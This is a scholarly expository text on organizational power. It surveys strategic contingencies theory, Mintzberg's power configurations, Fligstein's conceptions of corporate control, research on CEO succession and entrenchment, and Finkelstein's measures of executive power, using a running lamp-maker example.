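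Whoever controls a small sum on top of a department's usual budget can influence the whole department for a few percent of what it costs to run. O'Byrne, following Pfeffer, notes that people treat last year's budget as theirs by right and feel a cut much more strongly than an equal gain. They defend this base hard, so it changes little. An extra sum, however, may arrive with no particular purpose. The department soon uses it to hire someone or start a project, and then depends on the money.

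But perhaps the most effective method is to influence what counts as critical. When Salancik and Pfeffer asked how a university should divide its budget, departments with many students favored student numbers, and departments with many grants favored grants. Both criteria are defensible. Once a department's criterion is adopted, it no longer has to argue for its budget, because the formula sets the amount. Levinthal and Pham's simulated divisions held on to power in much the same way, by keeping the performance measure on which they did well.

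The best evidence that power can outlast its causes comes from a 1989 study by Ran Lachman, which O'Byrne describes in detail. Lachman repeated the Hickson team's measurements at two points over two years. Both times, departments that coped with uncertainty, were central and were hard to replace had more power, as in the breweries. But the best predictor of a department's power at the end was its power at the start, and once Lachman took account of that, changes in these conditions did not predict its later power.

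Lachman suggested that coping, centrality and being hard to replace might be signs of power rather than its sources. A powerful department can claim the interesting problems and keep others from learning how to solve them. A less damaging reading is that two years is too short. If a department takes five years to lose its committee seats, a two-year study will find no change. O'Byrne favors something like this, and suggests that people need time to recognize that conditions have changed. Either way, the brewery study and others like it, which measured everything at once, can show only that departments that cope tend to have power, not that they gain it by starting to cope.

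### Contingencies that firms make for themselves

A firm's own strategy can also create critical problems. Hambrick (1981), in *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams*, studied individual executives and distinguished these problems from those created by the firm's environment. Executives had a lot of power if they coped with the main requirement that their industry imposed, either by running the relevant function or by keeping watch on the relevant part of the outside world. Within each industry, power also depended on whether an executive coped with the problems that the firm's particular strategy had created.

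This complicates the path from uncertainty to goals. Suppose two lamp makers sell to the same stores. One has chosen long production runs, so a jammed line is a disaster and the engineer who can clear it matters a great deal. The other has chosen variety and needs four new models every spring, so its designers matter more. In both firms, power goes to people who cope with important problems, but whoever chose the strategy helped determine which problems were important. A head of production who gets an automatic line approved also makes production harder to overrule next time.

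Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities to compare two versions of the theory. In the original version, by Hickson and colleagues, control of contingencies results from coping with uncertainty, being central and being hard to replace. In the modified version, control instead affects how strongly those conditions are related to power. A university's computing staff, for example, might be skilled, central and irreplaceable, but have little influence if a dean decides which of their jobs come first. The results partly supported the modified version, though the sample was fairly small.

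### Who decides what is strategic

Stewart Clegg, the theory's sharpest critic, started out as Hickson's doctoral student. *Tales of power*, Clegg's interview with Marco Berti, recounts how he took the Alberta questionnaire to a brewery in Halifax, England, in 1971. The senior managers were oddly nervous. About a week later, Clegg read in the press that a much larger brewer was taking the company over, and guessed that the managers had let him in because they thought he knew. He also came to feel that the categories in the questionnaire were the researchers' and not the managers'. A ranking of the brewery's departments could in any case have shown little about what a new owner would do to all of them.

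Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that Hickson and colleagues had produced a theory of managerial influence that took its context of power for granted. They could predict which department would have influence once everyone had accepted certain rules about who owns the firm, what it is for and who may decide what, but they could not explain where those rules came from or whom the rules favored.

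In *Doing power work*, Clegg recalls an example from his job as a laborer on a building site. The joiners, who built the wooden molds for concrete, had an agreement that they would not work in inclement weather. One day a few flakes of snow fell, and the head of the team declared the weather inclement and led everyone back to the hut for tea. The weather was unpleasant but not really bad enough to stop work. The joiners were actually bothered that they kept missing their bonus because the project manager was so disorganized that materials didn't arrive on time.

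Hickson's theory explains part of the joiners' power, since they were hard to replace that morning and the work stopped as soon as they did. But the snow gave them power only because a rule left "inclement" undefined. If the contract had set a minimum temperature, the same snow would not have helped them. Maintenance workers in the tobacco monopoly were likewise powerful partly because machines break, but also because seniority rules had left everyone else with no means of bargaining and management tolerated the missing documents.

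Clegg also criticized the method, objecting that the numbers in the 1971 and 1974 work referred to hypothetical situations. He drew on the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who had argued that people can exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up. The powerful may refuse to hear a demand, or the weak may not make it because they can guess the answer. A questionnaire about who influences which decisions will miss both. If nobody at the lamp maker has ever suggested sharing the profits with the packers, no department will appear to have blocked the idea.

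In *Actors and Systems*, Crozier and Friedberg (1980) argued that power inside organizations is not just the product of a larger system of domination, because people bargain in every relationship and will go on doing so under any rules. They also treated rules as a source of uncertainty. Some uncertainties, like a breakdown or a fall in demand, are "objective" in the short run. Others are artificial. People create them through the distribution of authority, channels of information or legal constraints, and can use them to offset the objective ones. A vague clause about the weather is an artificial uncertainty, and the joiners who invoked it were using it to bargain with their employer rather than coping with an objective uncertainty.

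This answers the claim that a theory of uncertainty has to ignore rules, but it doesn't answer Clegg's question about who makes the rules. Cathy Enz raised another difficulty in 1986. She argued that the theory assumes everyone in the organization accepts the same goals, although departments see the goals, and therefore the critical problems, differently. She proposed that power goes to departments whose values are closest to those of senior management. Which problems are critical also depends on what the firm wants. Late switches are critical to a firm that wants long, steady production runs, but only a nuisance to one that would rather hold its cash and make fewer lamps. So a researcher who uses power to explain a firm's goals, and critical problems to explain who has power, has to know at least one of the goals already.

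Sometimes it hardly matters whose goal the researcher starts from. When a bank is about to close the lamp maker, production, sales and finance can't pursue any of their plans unless somebody satisfies the bank. Once the loan is repaid, the firm may have several problems it could survive without solving, such as old machines, a dull catalog and a thin cash reserve. Which of these is "critical" then depends largely on who is in charge.

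## Mintzberg's types of organizational power

The Canadian management scholar Henry Mintzberg wanted a theory of power that covered outsiders as well as the people inside an organization. The lamp maker's bank, which can close the firm, is one such outsider, and the new owner who was about to take over the brewery that Clegg visited is another. Neither would appear in a ranking of the firm's departments. *Power in and around organizations* (Mintzberg, 1983) sorted organizations by who has power inside and outside them, and *Power and Organization Life Cycles* (Mintzberg, 1984) condensed the scheme into an article.

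### Outsiders and insiders

Mintzberg used the term "influencer" for anyone who tries to affect what an organization does. The outside influencers are the owners, the associates (suppliers, customers, partners and competitors), employee associations such as unions, and publics ranging from the neighbors to the government. He also counted the directors as outside influencers. They meet only occasionally but can usually dismiss the chief executive.

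The inside influencers work for the organization full time. They correspond to the five parts of an organization that Mintzberg (1980) had distinguished in *Structure in fives*. The chief executive is at the top, and line managers pass authority down to the operators, who make the product. Analysts design the plans and standards. At the lamp maker, one of them times how long it takes to fit a switch. Support staff, such as lawyers and cooks, help indirectly. Mintzberg added the organization's ideology, the beliefs its members share, because these can settle a decision without anyone giving an order.

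Mintzberg called all the outsiders the external coalition and all the insiders the internal coalition. These groups are wider than the dominant coalition because they include people who compete for power and lose.

### What produces each kind of coalition

An external coalition is dominated when a single outsider, or a group of outsiders who agree, holds most of the power. According to *Configuração de poder nas organizações* (Vargas, 1998), this typically happens when the organization depends critically on that outsider or when the law gives the outsider a special right. The coalition is divided when a few outsiders with different demands share the power, and passive when no outsider tries to exercise much power.

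Owners are often passive when there are many of them. Suppose that closer supervision would add $1 million to the lamp maker's value, but would cost whoever did it $20,000 in time and legal fees. An owner with half the shares would gain $500,000 and should go ahead. If a thousand people held equal shares, each would gain only $1,000, so none would bother. Mintzberg took this argument from the economist Mancur Olson.

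The internal coalition can take five forms:

- **Personalized:** a leader controls people through direct orders. This is common in new organizations, which have no procedures yet.
- **Bureaucratic:** formal standards control the work. Repetitive work encourages this, and so does an outsider who wants control without having to manage.
- **Ideologic:** shared beliefs guide people, often after a charismatic founder has left.
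- **Professional:** experts have the power because the work is too complex to do without them.
- **Politicized:** people pursue their own ends through conflict. This happens when outsiders pull them in different directions or when no other form of control is strong enough.

The external and internal coalitions affect each other. A dominant outsider encourages bureaucracy inside the organization. Conflict in either coalition spreads to the other because the people quarreling look for allies there. Any strong focus of power inside, whether a leader, a set of rules, a belief or a profession, tends to make outsiders passive. The three external and five internal forms give fifteen combinations, but Mintzberg expected only six to be common. He thought the other nine would probably be less stable and full of conflict.

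### Who sets the goals in each type

| Type | External coalition | Internal coalition | Who sets the goals | What the goals tend to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Dominated | Bureaucratic | The dominant outsider | Clear and measurable, such as profit |
| Closed system | Passive | Bureaucratic | Senior managers and analysts | Growth of the organization |
| Autocracy | Passive | Personalized | The leader | Whatever the leader wants |
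| Missionary | Passive | Ideologic | The members, through shared beliefs | Preserving or spreading the mission |
| Meritocracy | Passive | Professional | The experts | Good professional work, and the experts' own interests |
| Political arena | Divided | Politicized | Nobody for long | Many conflicting personal aims |

An outsider who controls an instrument appoints the chief executive, sets a target and checks the results. The target has to be measurable so that the outsider can check it without running the organization. This arrangement lasts only as long as the outsider stays interested, and heirs, for example, often lose interest in a firm they have inherited.

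In a closed system, no one outside the organization checks its administrators, and growth becomes the goal because it serves them. The system is closed only to outside influence, and may itself be very active in influencing its customers or the government. Mintzberg considered it one of the two most stable types. If senior managers lose touch with the market, younger managers may overthrow them but keep the same structure.

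The other very stable type is the meritocracy, such as a university or a hospital. New specialists may displace older ones, but experts stay in charge. They are often more loyal to their profession than to their employer, since they can take their skills elsewhere.

Autocracies are the most fragile because, as Mintzberg put it, "one heart attack can literally wipe out their prime coordinating mechanism." A missionary organization that isolates itself to protect its beliefs may run out of members or money, but if it mixes with the rest of society, its beliefs may fade into routine. The Israeli kibbutzim rotated people through administrative posts so that no separate class of managers would form.

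How long a political arena lasts depends on how intense the conflict is. Intense conflict, whether between two camps or among everybody, either ends soon or destroys the organization. Moderate conflict can go on for years, as what Mintzberg called a shaky alliance between two camps or as bargaining that spreads through the whole organization and becomes its normal way of making decisions. Conflict can also be useful, for instance when it removes a leader who has lost touch.

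### From a founder to scattered shareholders

Suppose that the lamp maker's founder hired everyone, set every price and approved every model. The stores and the bank made few demands, because too many could have ruined a new firm. The founder liked handsome lamps and sold them for barely more than they cost, so an observer would have inferred that the firm's goal was to make handsome lamps. This firm was an autocracy, a type that can last for decades. Henry Ford kept personal control of his car company into old age and, in Mintzberg's judgment, almost destroyed it.

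Then the founder died, and nobody else knew how the whole business worked. The heirs sold it to an investor, who appointed a new chief executive and demanded a 12% return. For a while, the old managers refused to give up the handsome models. Mintzberg cites a real case in which employees of an elite French furniture maker resisted an American parent that wanted conventional mass production. Once the managers gave in, the firm was an instrument, and its revealed goal was profit.

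As the firm grew, it sold shares to the public to pay for new factories, and the investor's stake fell from 100% to 60% and then to 15%. The managers contributed to this dilution by buying a maker of garden furniture with new shares, which also made the firm harder for an outsider to supervise. Eventually no shareholder had much influence, and the managers replaced the profit target with one for sales growth. Mintzberg considered this change from instrument to closed system natural, partly because the managers could keep the same reports and rules. He cited research suggesting that American corporations came to favor growth over profit as their ownership dispersed.

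A closed system may in time become a political arena. Its managers start to fight over the surplus, and outsiders ask why nobody is supervising them. Mintzberg's example of outside pressure is the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who repeatedly challenged General Motors. At the lamp maker, a shareholder group might demand dividends while a union demands job guarantees, each with allies among the managers. An observer of one year's budget might infer a goal that the next year's budget contradicted.

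The firm could have developed differently. If the founder had been charismatic and the heirs had kept outsiders away, the staff might have made the love of handsome lamps a shared ideology, and the firm a missionary organization. If the firm had needed highly trained experts, they might have taken over early and made it a meritocracy. Mintzberg counted 36 conceivable transitions, including those in which a type renews itself, and said that examples of all 36 were easy to find. He considered nine the most common, because forces within the organization drive them, and another two somewhat less common.

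Mintzberg's life cycle is hard to test because he allowed outside events to cause any transition. A firm that goes from closed system back to instrument doesn't refute it, since he predicted only which transitions are most frequent among many organizations. He acknowledged that checking this would require researchers to follow a wide variety of organizations for a long time, and that evidence was especially sparse on how organizations die.

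### Tests of the types

Mintzberg's best-supported claim is probably that organizations under outside control tend to be more centralized and have more formal rules. He cited six earlier studies for it, two of which Hickson had co-written.

Tests of the six types come mostly from Brazil, where Maria das Graças Torres da Paz developed a questionnaire about them in 1996. Paz looked at which answers went together and found four of the types: autocracy, closed system, missionary and meritocracy. The statements about the instrument and the political arena formed a single group. This fits the theory poorly, because one outsider has most of the power in an instrument and nobody does in a political arena. Employees may not be able to tell the two apart, because in both they see decisions that serve somebody else's interests.

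Vargas gave the questionnaire to 1,013 employees of Embrapa, Brazil's state agricultural research company. The missionary type scored highest, at 3.91 on a five-point scale, and meritocracy came second, at 3.19, even though Embrapa depends on its scientists and should therefore be a meritocracy. According to Mintzberg, the two types combine poorly because shared beliefs require equality and expertise creates differences in status. The scientific staff also considered Embrapa less of a meritocracy than the support staff did, although the scientists were supposed to hold the power.

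Vargas's explanation is that Embrapa, founded in 1973 to modernize Brazilian farming, had hired many of its scientists straight from university and paid for their further degrees. They were experts who also believed in the mission. Employees with more years of service gave higher missionary scores, and Vargas inferred that Embrapa was becoming a meritocracy as they retired. But people who never believed in the mission may instead have left early, and a survey done at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

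A later version of the questionnaire did separate all six types. Paz and Neiva (2014), in *O Poder discriminante da escala de configuração do poder organizacional*, surveyed 3,589 people in about 20 organizations. The organizations had different profiles, and all six types helped to tell them apart. This is good evidence that the questionnaire measures something about organizations and not just individual employees' moods, but it doesn't show that each organization belongs to one type. When Garcia surveyed 39 teachers at each of two private colleges, two types stood out at each: missionary and closed system at one, autocracy and missionary at the other.

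All these results depend on what employees believe about power. A stronger study would measure the external coalition separately, for example from share registers and loan agreements, and test whether firms with one dominant owner are more bureaucratic and pursue more measurable goals.

Research on executives contradicts one part of Mintzberg's theory, that a leader's tight personal control would prevent most politics. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988) found that autocratic chief executives engage in politics themselves and provoke it among their subordinates. Subordinates who can't argue openly with the leader may try to get their way secretly instead.

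Mintzberg also had a closely related typology of organizational structures, in which autocracy, for example, corresponds to "simple structure". In 1993 Harold Doty, William Glick and George Huber tested it with data from top executives of 128 American organizations. Organizations whose structure suited their circumstances, by Mintzberg's definition, were no more effective than the rest. The test depended on how a few experts translated his descriptions into numbers, and it concerned structure rather than power, but it is still the most serious negative result for his approach.

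Ferreira, Gimenez and Grave (2003), in *Modelo de configurações*, got a more favorable result from 47 organizations in southern Brazil. Managers answered a questionnaire, then read descriptions of seven structural types and chose the one closest to their own organization. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire was valid because its results agreed with the managers' choices. However, this agreement mainly shows that the managers were consistent with themselves, and the organizations were a convenience sample.

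### Do the types exist?

Ferreira and colleagues describe the organization theorist Lex Donaldson as one of the most severe critics of this approach. He objected that it has little empirical support. If hardly any organization matches a type, it is unclear what the types explain.

Mintzberg answered "yes and no" to the question of whether these types exist. No organization is as simple as a pure type, but some at times have a leading tendency that a type describes. He compared the types to caricatures, which exaggerate differences to make them easier to see. He has since reduced the number of basic forms, and in 2024 he published an article called "Four Forms That Fit Most Organizations". But in *Simply Organizing* he warns that no organization fits any form perfectly and that many are hybrids.

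Mintzberg's favorite hybrid is the symphony orchestra, which needs both the conductor's personal control and the musicians' expertise. The two are in tension, but the arrangement can last. A theory with only pure types would misdescribe the orchestra as a failed autocracy or a failed meritocracy.

With enough hybrids, the scheme can describe any organization, so it predicts very little. Mintzberg's claim that mixed forms of power bring at least moderate conflict is still testable, and Embrapa, which mixes ideology and expertise, is slight evidence against it. Its combined score for instrument and political arena was lower than its scores for missionary, meritocracy and closed system, so employees apparently didn't see it as especially political. Perhaps this is because the same scientists had both the expertise and the beliefs, whereas in an orchestra the conductor and the musicians hold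 different kinds of power. If so, conflict depends less on how many kinds of power an organization combines than on whether rival groups hold them.

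## How control passes between groups of executives

Mintzberg allowed that younger managers may overthrow their superiors and keep the structure, but his types don't show what kind of manager takes over. The sociologist Neil Fligstein studied this by compiling a new list of the hundred largest nonfinancial corporations in the United States about every ten years from 1919 to 1979 and recording each president's **functional background**, the field in which an executive built a career. The early presidents tended to be founders or people who had come up through manufacturing. Presidents from sales and marketing became more common in the middle decades, followed by presidents from finance, especially from the 1960s.

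### From the factory to the finance department

Fligstein (1993), in *The Transformation of Corporate Control*, explains these shifts by what executives believed a large firm had to do to survive. He calls such a set of beliefs a "conception of control", and describes four that succeeded one another:

| Conception of control | The firm's main problem | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Competitors who undercut its prices | Ruin them, buy them or form a cartel with them |
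| Manufacturing | Costly or unreliable production | Buy up suppliers, produce in bulk and keep prices steady |
| Sales and marketing | Too few customers | New products, brands and advertising |
| Finance | Capital that earns too little | Buy and sell whole businesses according to their returns |

Suppose the lamp maker's profits fall by a fifth. The head of production blames the cost per lamp and asks for a new production line. The head of sales thinks the lamps look dated and asks for more models. The head of finance points out that money invested in lamps earns 4% a year, while a maker of garden furniture earns 9%, and asks to buy the furniture maker. All three may be right about the facts. But each proposes a remedy that calls for the work their own department does best, so whoever wins the argument about the problem will probably gain power from solving it.

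Fligstein argues that government policy did more than market forces to decide which conception prevailed. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlawed cartels, which made direct control of competitors risky. The Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950 made it much harder for a big firm to buy a competitor or a supplier. A firm that still wanted to grow by acquisition had to look in other industries, where its engineers and salespeople had little to contribute. Finance executives could compare a steel mill with a frozen-food company by return on capital, without knowing much about either.

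Diversification also changed how firms organized themselves. In the multidivisional form, each product line has a division with its own factories and sales staff, and a head office allocates capital among the divisions. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in 1962 that firms adopt this structure because they have diversified. *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* (Fligstein 2000, first published in 1985) found that firms with several product lines, related or not, tended to adopt it, but so did firms whose presidents came from sales or finance and firms whose competitors had already adopted it.

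The result about presidents matters most here because the multidivisional form is a visible choice about how to run a firm, and its adoption was associated with the president's background. The result also suggests a cycle in which a sales or finance president sets up divisions, the head office then needs a common measure to compare them, and the people who supply that measure become more important. Imitation also spreads the structure, including to firms that may have had no pressing need for it. Such imitation is harder to reconcile with a theory in which power depends on a firm's own uncertainties, unless those include whether the firm looks well run.

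Fligstein's history has two weaknesses as evidence of struggles inside firms. The list of the largest firms changed from decade to decade, so the share of finance presidents could rise because firms already run by finance people grew into the top hundred, even if no department lost power inside any firm. And a board that had already decided to diversify may have picked a finance president to carry out the plan. The history is better evidence that the ruling definition of "the problem" changed along with the people in charge.

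### Whether finance kept its hold

In *The circulation of corporate control*, Ocasio and Kim (1999) tested whether the dominance that finance executives seemed to have gained by 1979 was permanent. They examined the backgrounds of 275 new chief executives appointed by large American manufacturing firms between 1981 and 1992. They treated each appointment as both a contest for the job and a struggle within the firm's political coalition over its agenda and strategy.

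They found that chief executives from finance were becoming obsolete, both politically and in their ideas. The conditions that had favored finance had also changed. This fits what happened to conglomerates, firms that had bought businesses in many unrelated industries. In the 1980s corporate raiders bought a number of them and broke them up, because the parts sold for more than the whole. Finance executives whose best argument for running a firm had been their skill in assembling conglomerates could no longer rely on it.

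Ocasio and Kim found that internal struggles over control helped explain who got the top job, even after they accounted for two other explanations. The theory of strategic contingencies predicts that the job will go to someone from the department that handles the firm's critical problem. The other explanation is that firms copy each other until they look alike. Ocasio and Kim concluded that conceptions of control are "styles, rather than institutions", meaning that they compete with one another and vary between industries instead of being taken for granted. If this is right, finance was never as secure as its share of presidents suggested, and executives with other views of the firm were always waiting for it to fail.

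A group of executives can keep some influence after losing the top job. From the 1960s on, big American firms increasingly made a chief financial officer the second in command. A production specialist who became chief executive in 1990 would often have had to defend every new factory to a colleague who judged it by its return on capital. To decide whether finance had lost control, one would have to look at which factories the firm built.

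Benson and Worrell studied 832 more recent chief executive successions, from 1992 to 2009, and found that firms had become more likely to choose someone with the same functional background as the last chief executive. This is what Pfeffer and Salancik would expect of a group that picks people like itself. But a firm whose main problem stays the same might also still need the same kind of expert, and Benson and Worrell did find that research-oriented firms were more likely to hire people from engineering or manufacturing. We therefore can't tell from repeated backgrounds whether the old group keeps its position by choosing similar people or because the firm still needs its expertise.

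It may also be getting harder to say which department a chief executive comes from. *Aging at the Very Top* (Kecht, Lizzeri and Saidi, 2026) shows that the age at which people become chief executives has risen sharply over several decades. The rise is concentrated outside the largest listed firms, and the main reason is that future chief executives now have longer and more varied careers at other companies first. Fligstein's categories suited people who had spent most of their working lives in one field, but someone who has spent eight years in sales, six in finance and ten running a division can't easily be counted as the finance department's candidate.

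### How long a chief executive stays in control

Pfeffer argued that leaders use their power to entrench themselves, which implies that a chief executive should become harder to remove with every year in office. The rival idea is the **circulation of power**, in which competitors within the organization replace the leader or group in control. *Impermanent Power, Contested Power*, a 1993 working paper, argues that circulation is likely because a chief executive's way of running the firm becomes obsolete as conditions change, and because opposition grows the longer that person stays.

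Ocasio (1994), in *Political-Dynamics and the Circulation of Power*, tested both ideas on chief executives of American industrial corporations from 1960 to 1990. He used event history analysis, a method for studying how long it takes until something happens. The quantity of interest is the hazard rate, which in yearly data is

h(t) = (chief executives who leave in their t-th year) / (chief executives still in office when that year begins).

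If 50 people reach their sixth year and 6 leave during it, the departure rate for that year is 12%. This rate should fall with tenure under entrenchment and rise under circulation.

Each prediction held for part of a chief executive's time in office. The rate of succession rose during the first decade and then slowly declined. Ocasio took this to mean that power circulates at first, but chief executives who survive the first ten years become entrenched.

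The decline is the weaker half of this evidence, because it could occur even if nobody became more powerful. Imagine 100 new chief executives. Half of them are in weak positions and have a 20% chance of leaving each year, and the other half are secure and have a 2% chance. In the first year, the overall rate is 11%. After ten years, about 5 of the first group and 41 of the second remain, and the rate has dropped to about 4%. Each person's position is exactly what it was on the first day, but most of the vulnerable people have gone. (The numbers are invented.)

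The rise has other possible explanations. Many people become chief executives in their fifties and retire at about 65, so departures would bunch around the tenth year without any contest. Ocasio used age to separate dismissals from retirements, which reduces this problem. Economists who study how workers and jobs match up suggest that a board needs a few years to learn whether it chose well. Removals should therefore become more common at first and then rarer as only the good matches remain, which would produce the same curve even without rivals.

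Ocasio's findings about boards are therefore more informative than the curve. Economic trouble led to succession when it coincided with a large board and long prior board tenure. In bad times, boards with more inside members (executives of the firm) were also more likely to replace the chief executive. Inside members know the firm well enough to see what is going wrong, and some of them want the job, although the conventional view was that they protect the boss who controls their careers. A theory of rivals inside the firm predicts this effect of inside members, but the matching theory gives no reason to expect it.

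There is also good evidence for entrenchment. In *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary (2017) followed American boards from 1918 to 2011. Boards became significantly more independent of management in the year they hired a new chief executive, then less independent with each year that person served. This need not contradict Ocasio. A chief executive who fills the board with colleagues makes it less independent, but some of those colleagues may take over when profits collapse.

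Poor results alone don't remove a chief executive. In *Three Essays on Structural Power in Corporate Governance*, Del Sordo (2025) examined firms in the S&P 1500 share index from 2000 to 2021 to test whether poor performance is necessary for a dismissal. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether it makes a dismissal more likely. Dismissals typically occurred only where total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends) was in the bottom half of its range. Yet many firms do badly for years and keep their leaders. Poor returns therefore seem to give rivals a chance to remove the chief executive, but whether anyone does so depends on something else, such as who sits on the board.

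Low return on assets, a measure of profit from the firm's accounts, was hardly a necessary condition for dismissing a chief executive. A lamp maker with idle factories but a rising share price probably wouldn't dismiss its chief executive because of the factories, though it might for other reasons. This is a clue to which results the board cares about, which is useful for inferring a firm's goals.

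### What new leaders change

A change of leader matters for the firm's goals only if the firm then does something different. Researchers long divided new chief executives into insiders, whom they expected to continue the old strategy, and outsiders, whom they expected to change it. Shen and Cannella (2002), in *Revisiting the Performance Consequences of CEO Succession*, thought this grouped together two kinds of insider. Followers take over from a chief executive who retires in the ordinary way and has often groomed them for the job. Contenders take over after a dismissal, which Shen and Cannella interpret as a sign that the contender won a power struggle.

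Firms seldom admit to dismissing a chief executive, so the researchers inferred dismissals from how the old chief executive left. They counted an insider who took over as a contender if the old chief executive had left both the job and the board before the age of 64. Among 228 successions at large American companies, mostly around 1990, they found 159 followers, 41 contenders and 28 outsiders. By this count, about seven in ten successions involved no obvious fight.

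Under both contenders and outsiders, more of the firm's other officers tended to leave within two years, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.21 in each case). Such departures are a poor measure of strategic change, although earlier researchers had used them as a sign of it. The lamp maker could replace its head of sales, its head of production and its lawyer, and still make the same fourteen models for the same stores. A better measure would be whether the firm shifted its spending, or entered or left a business.

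What Shen and Cannella measured after the succession was return on assets, averaged over three years. Outsiders did worse than followers by 2.65 percentage points, after allowing for the firm's earlier performance and a number of other differences. Contenders did about the same as followers. But the result for outsiders depended heavily on how many officers left. With T as the share of officers who left, the estimated effect of having an outsider was

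3.85 − 29.48 × T.

If 6% of the officers left, the outsider's firm did about 2 points better. At the average of 17% it did about 1 point worse, and at 28% more than 4 points worse. For contenders, departures seemed to help a little, though that estimate was much less certain. Shen and Cannella suggest that outsiders lose people they need because they don't know the firm well enough to judge whom to replace. Officers may also leave because they see that the firm is in trouble, and with only 28 outsiders, a few such firms could have a large effect on the results.

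None of this shows that contenders or outsiders changed the firm's goals. The case for expecting such a change is strongest when much of the team is replaced too. *Executive Succession, Strategic Reorientation and Performance Growth*, a study of the American cement industry from 1918 to 1986, argues that replacing only the chief executive or only the team brings gradual change, while replacing both brings a sharp break. This is roughly what one would expect if a dominant coalition runs the firm. A new president of the lamp maker inherits the bargains among the heads of production, sales and finance if they stay. If two of the three leave, there may be nobody left to insist on those bargains.

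A former chief executive can still influence the firm after a successor takes over. Del Sordo notes that some predecessors keep strong control over the succession or fail to hand over power properly, which leaves the new chief executive less freedom than the title suggests. Predecessors can also affect later performance without meaning to. In Shen and Cannella's data, it was best when the departing chief executive had served about 14 years, although they warn that this figure may be particular to their sample. They think that very short tenures leave a firm in disorder and very long ones leave it with outdated habits.

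### How the same politics can preserve a strategy and overturn it

Research on succession shows control changing hands on a particular date, but the balance of power may have been shifting for years beforehand. Levinthal and Pham designed their simulation to follow this shift. In every period, the following happens:

1. Each of the three divisions tries out a change to one of its own seven policies, and keeps the change if it improves the division's performance.
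2. The firm reviews either the common policy or the performance measure, chosen at random.
3. Each division works out whether it would do better under the alternative, given its present policies.
4. The firm switches if the divisions in favor contribute more to its performance, and therefore have more power, than those against.

Changes stopped after about 20 periods, because the winners had gained power and the losers had adapted. When conflict over the measure was low, the average number of divisions supporting the existing measure rose from 1.83 of the three at the start to 2.8 at the end. When conflict was high, hardly any division changed sides.

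In a stable market, a firm whose leader aimed at the good of the whole did better than this political firm at every level of conflict. But even that leader settled on the best common policy in fewer than 70% of runs, because the divisions had already adapted to whatever policy came first.

Next, they let one division's market grow. All three markets started at size 1, and the growing one gained 0.1 per period for 200 periods, by which time it made up more than 90% of the total. When conflict was low to moderate, the leader was surprisingly slower to change strategy than the political firm, with its self-interested divisions. The political firm changed late, when the divisions opposed to the existing strategy had 60 to 65% of the market, but the leader waited until they had more than 75%. The leader's extra delay is long, because if the growing division is the only one that objects, its market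 reaches 60% of the total after 20 periods but 75% only after 50.

A small example shows why. Suppose the lamp maker now has separate divisions for hospitals, stores and exports. The hospital market has grown to size 3, while the other two are still at size 1. Each division's performance is its market size times how well its policies work, on a scale from 0 to 1. (These numbers are also invented.)

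| | Hospitals | Stores | Exports | Whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old strategy | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| New strategy, at first | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| New strategy, once everyone has adapted | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.2 |

The leader compares 3.4 with 3.1 and keeps the old strategy. In the political firm, the hospital division gains from the switch and has 1.8 of the 3.4 units of power, or 53%, so the firm switches. The other two divisions lose at first but then adapt, and the firm ends up at 4.2. The hospital division didn't intend to help the whole firm, but because it didn't care about the others' losses, the firm got through a temporary decline that the leader wouldn't accept.

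This advantage disappears when conflict is high (δ above about 0.5). The division in charge then gains so much from the existing measure that the gain can outweigh a much larger market, while the leader can see more clearly which measure is best. The advantage also depends on the divisions having their own policy choices to adapt. When Levinthal and Pham removed those choices, the leader switched at about 50% of the market, as it should, and outperformed the political firm at every level of conflict. Giving each division an equal vote did much worse than either arrangement in the changing market, where two small divisions can outvote one that brings in most of the business.

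The comparison is somewhat unfair to the leader, who considers one choice at a time and assumes the divisions will keep their present policies. A leader who foresaw that stores and exports would adapt could compare 3.4 with 4.2 and switch at once. Real executives presumably have some such foresight, but they also have to persuade people who can point to the immediate loss.

A new coalition seldom changes everything at once. At a moderate level of conflict, the change was to the performance measure in more than 75% of cases, and to both the measure and the common policy in only about 6%. A new measure could then lead the divisions to favor a new common policy. Something similar may have happened when finance executives led diversified firms to judge every business by its return on capital, so that selling a factory could count as an improvement.

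The political version of the model has no board and no chief executive to dismiss, so the hospital division gets its way in the same period that its power first exceeds one half. In a real firm, the division would still have to get its candidate appointed, and if Del Sordo's results are a guide, it might have to wait for the share price to fall.

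## How power within top management teams is measured

Researchers have to estimate the power of real executives, whereas a division's power in Levinthal and Pham's simulation is a known number. The easiest method is to count who holds a senior post, but this gives everyone counted the same weight. Finkelstein (1991), in *Power in Top Management Teams*, points out that most large firms have many officers, while a smaller subset is usually responsible for setting policy.

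Measuring power in a top management team requires looking beyond the chief executive. *Power Relationships Among Top Managers* (2006) asked top managers at 51 hospitals about the power relationships in their own teams. The chief executive was almost always the most powerful member, but no hospital had a dominant chief executive with powerless colleagues.

### Finkelstein's four dimensions

In 1992 Finkelstein published a way to estimate each executive's power from public records. Like Thompson, he thought power goes to people who can cope with uncertainty, and he distinguished four kinds of power by the source of the uncertainty.

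| Dimension | Source of uncertainty | Typical indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Other managers | Share of colleagues with a higher title, pay relative to the best-paid manager, number of titles |
| Ownership | The board | Shares held, being the founder or related to the founder |
| Expert | Customers, suppliers, competitors and government | Experience in a function that the firm's environment makes critical, number of functions and positions held |
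| Prestige | Wider institutions, such as banks and government | Seats on other companies' boards and on nonprofit boards, an elite education |

Expert power takes the most judgment to score because the researcher must first decide which function is critical, a question Hambrick studied industry by industry in 1981. Researchers can score the other three kinds of power with little more than annual reports and directories.

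Finkelstein's data covered 1,763 managers at 102 American firms in three industries from 1978 to 1982. He tested the indicators in three studies, which included a comparison with executives' own ratings of power, and found strong support for the four dimensions. The comparison matters because titles, pay and board seats could be correlated with one another but only weakly related to influence. However, it is not a fully independent check, since people may rate a colleague as powerful because of their title.

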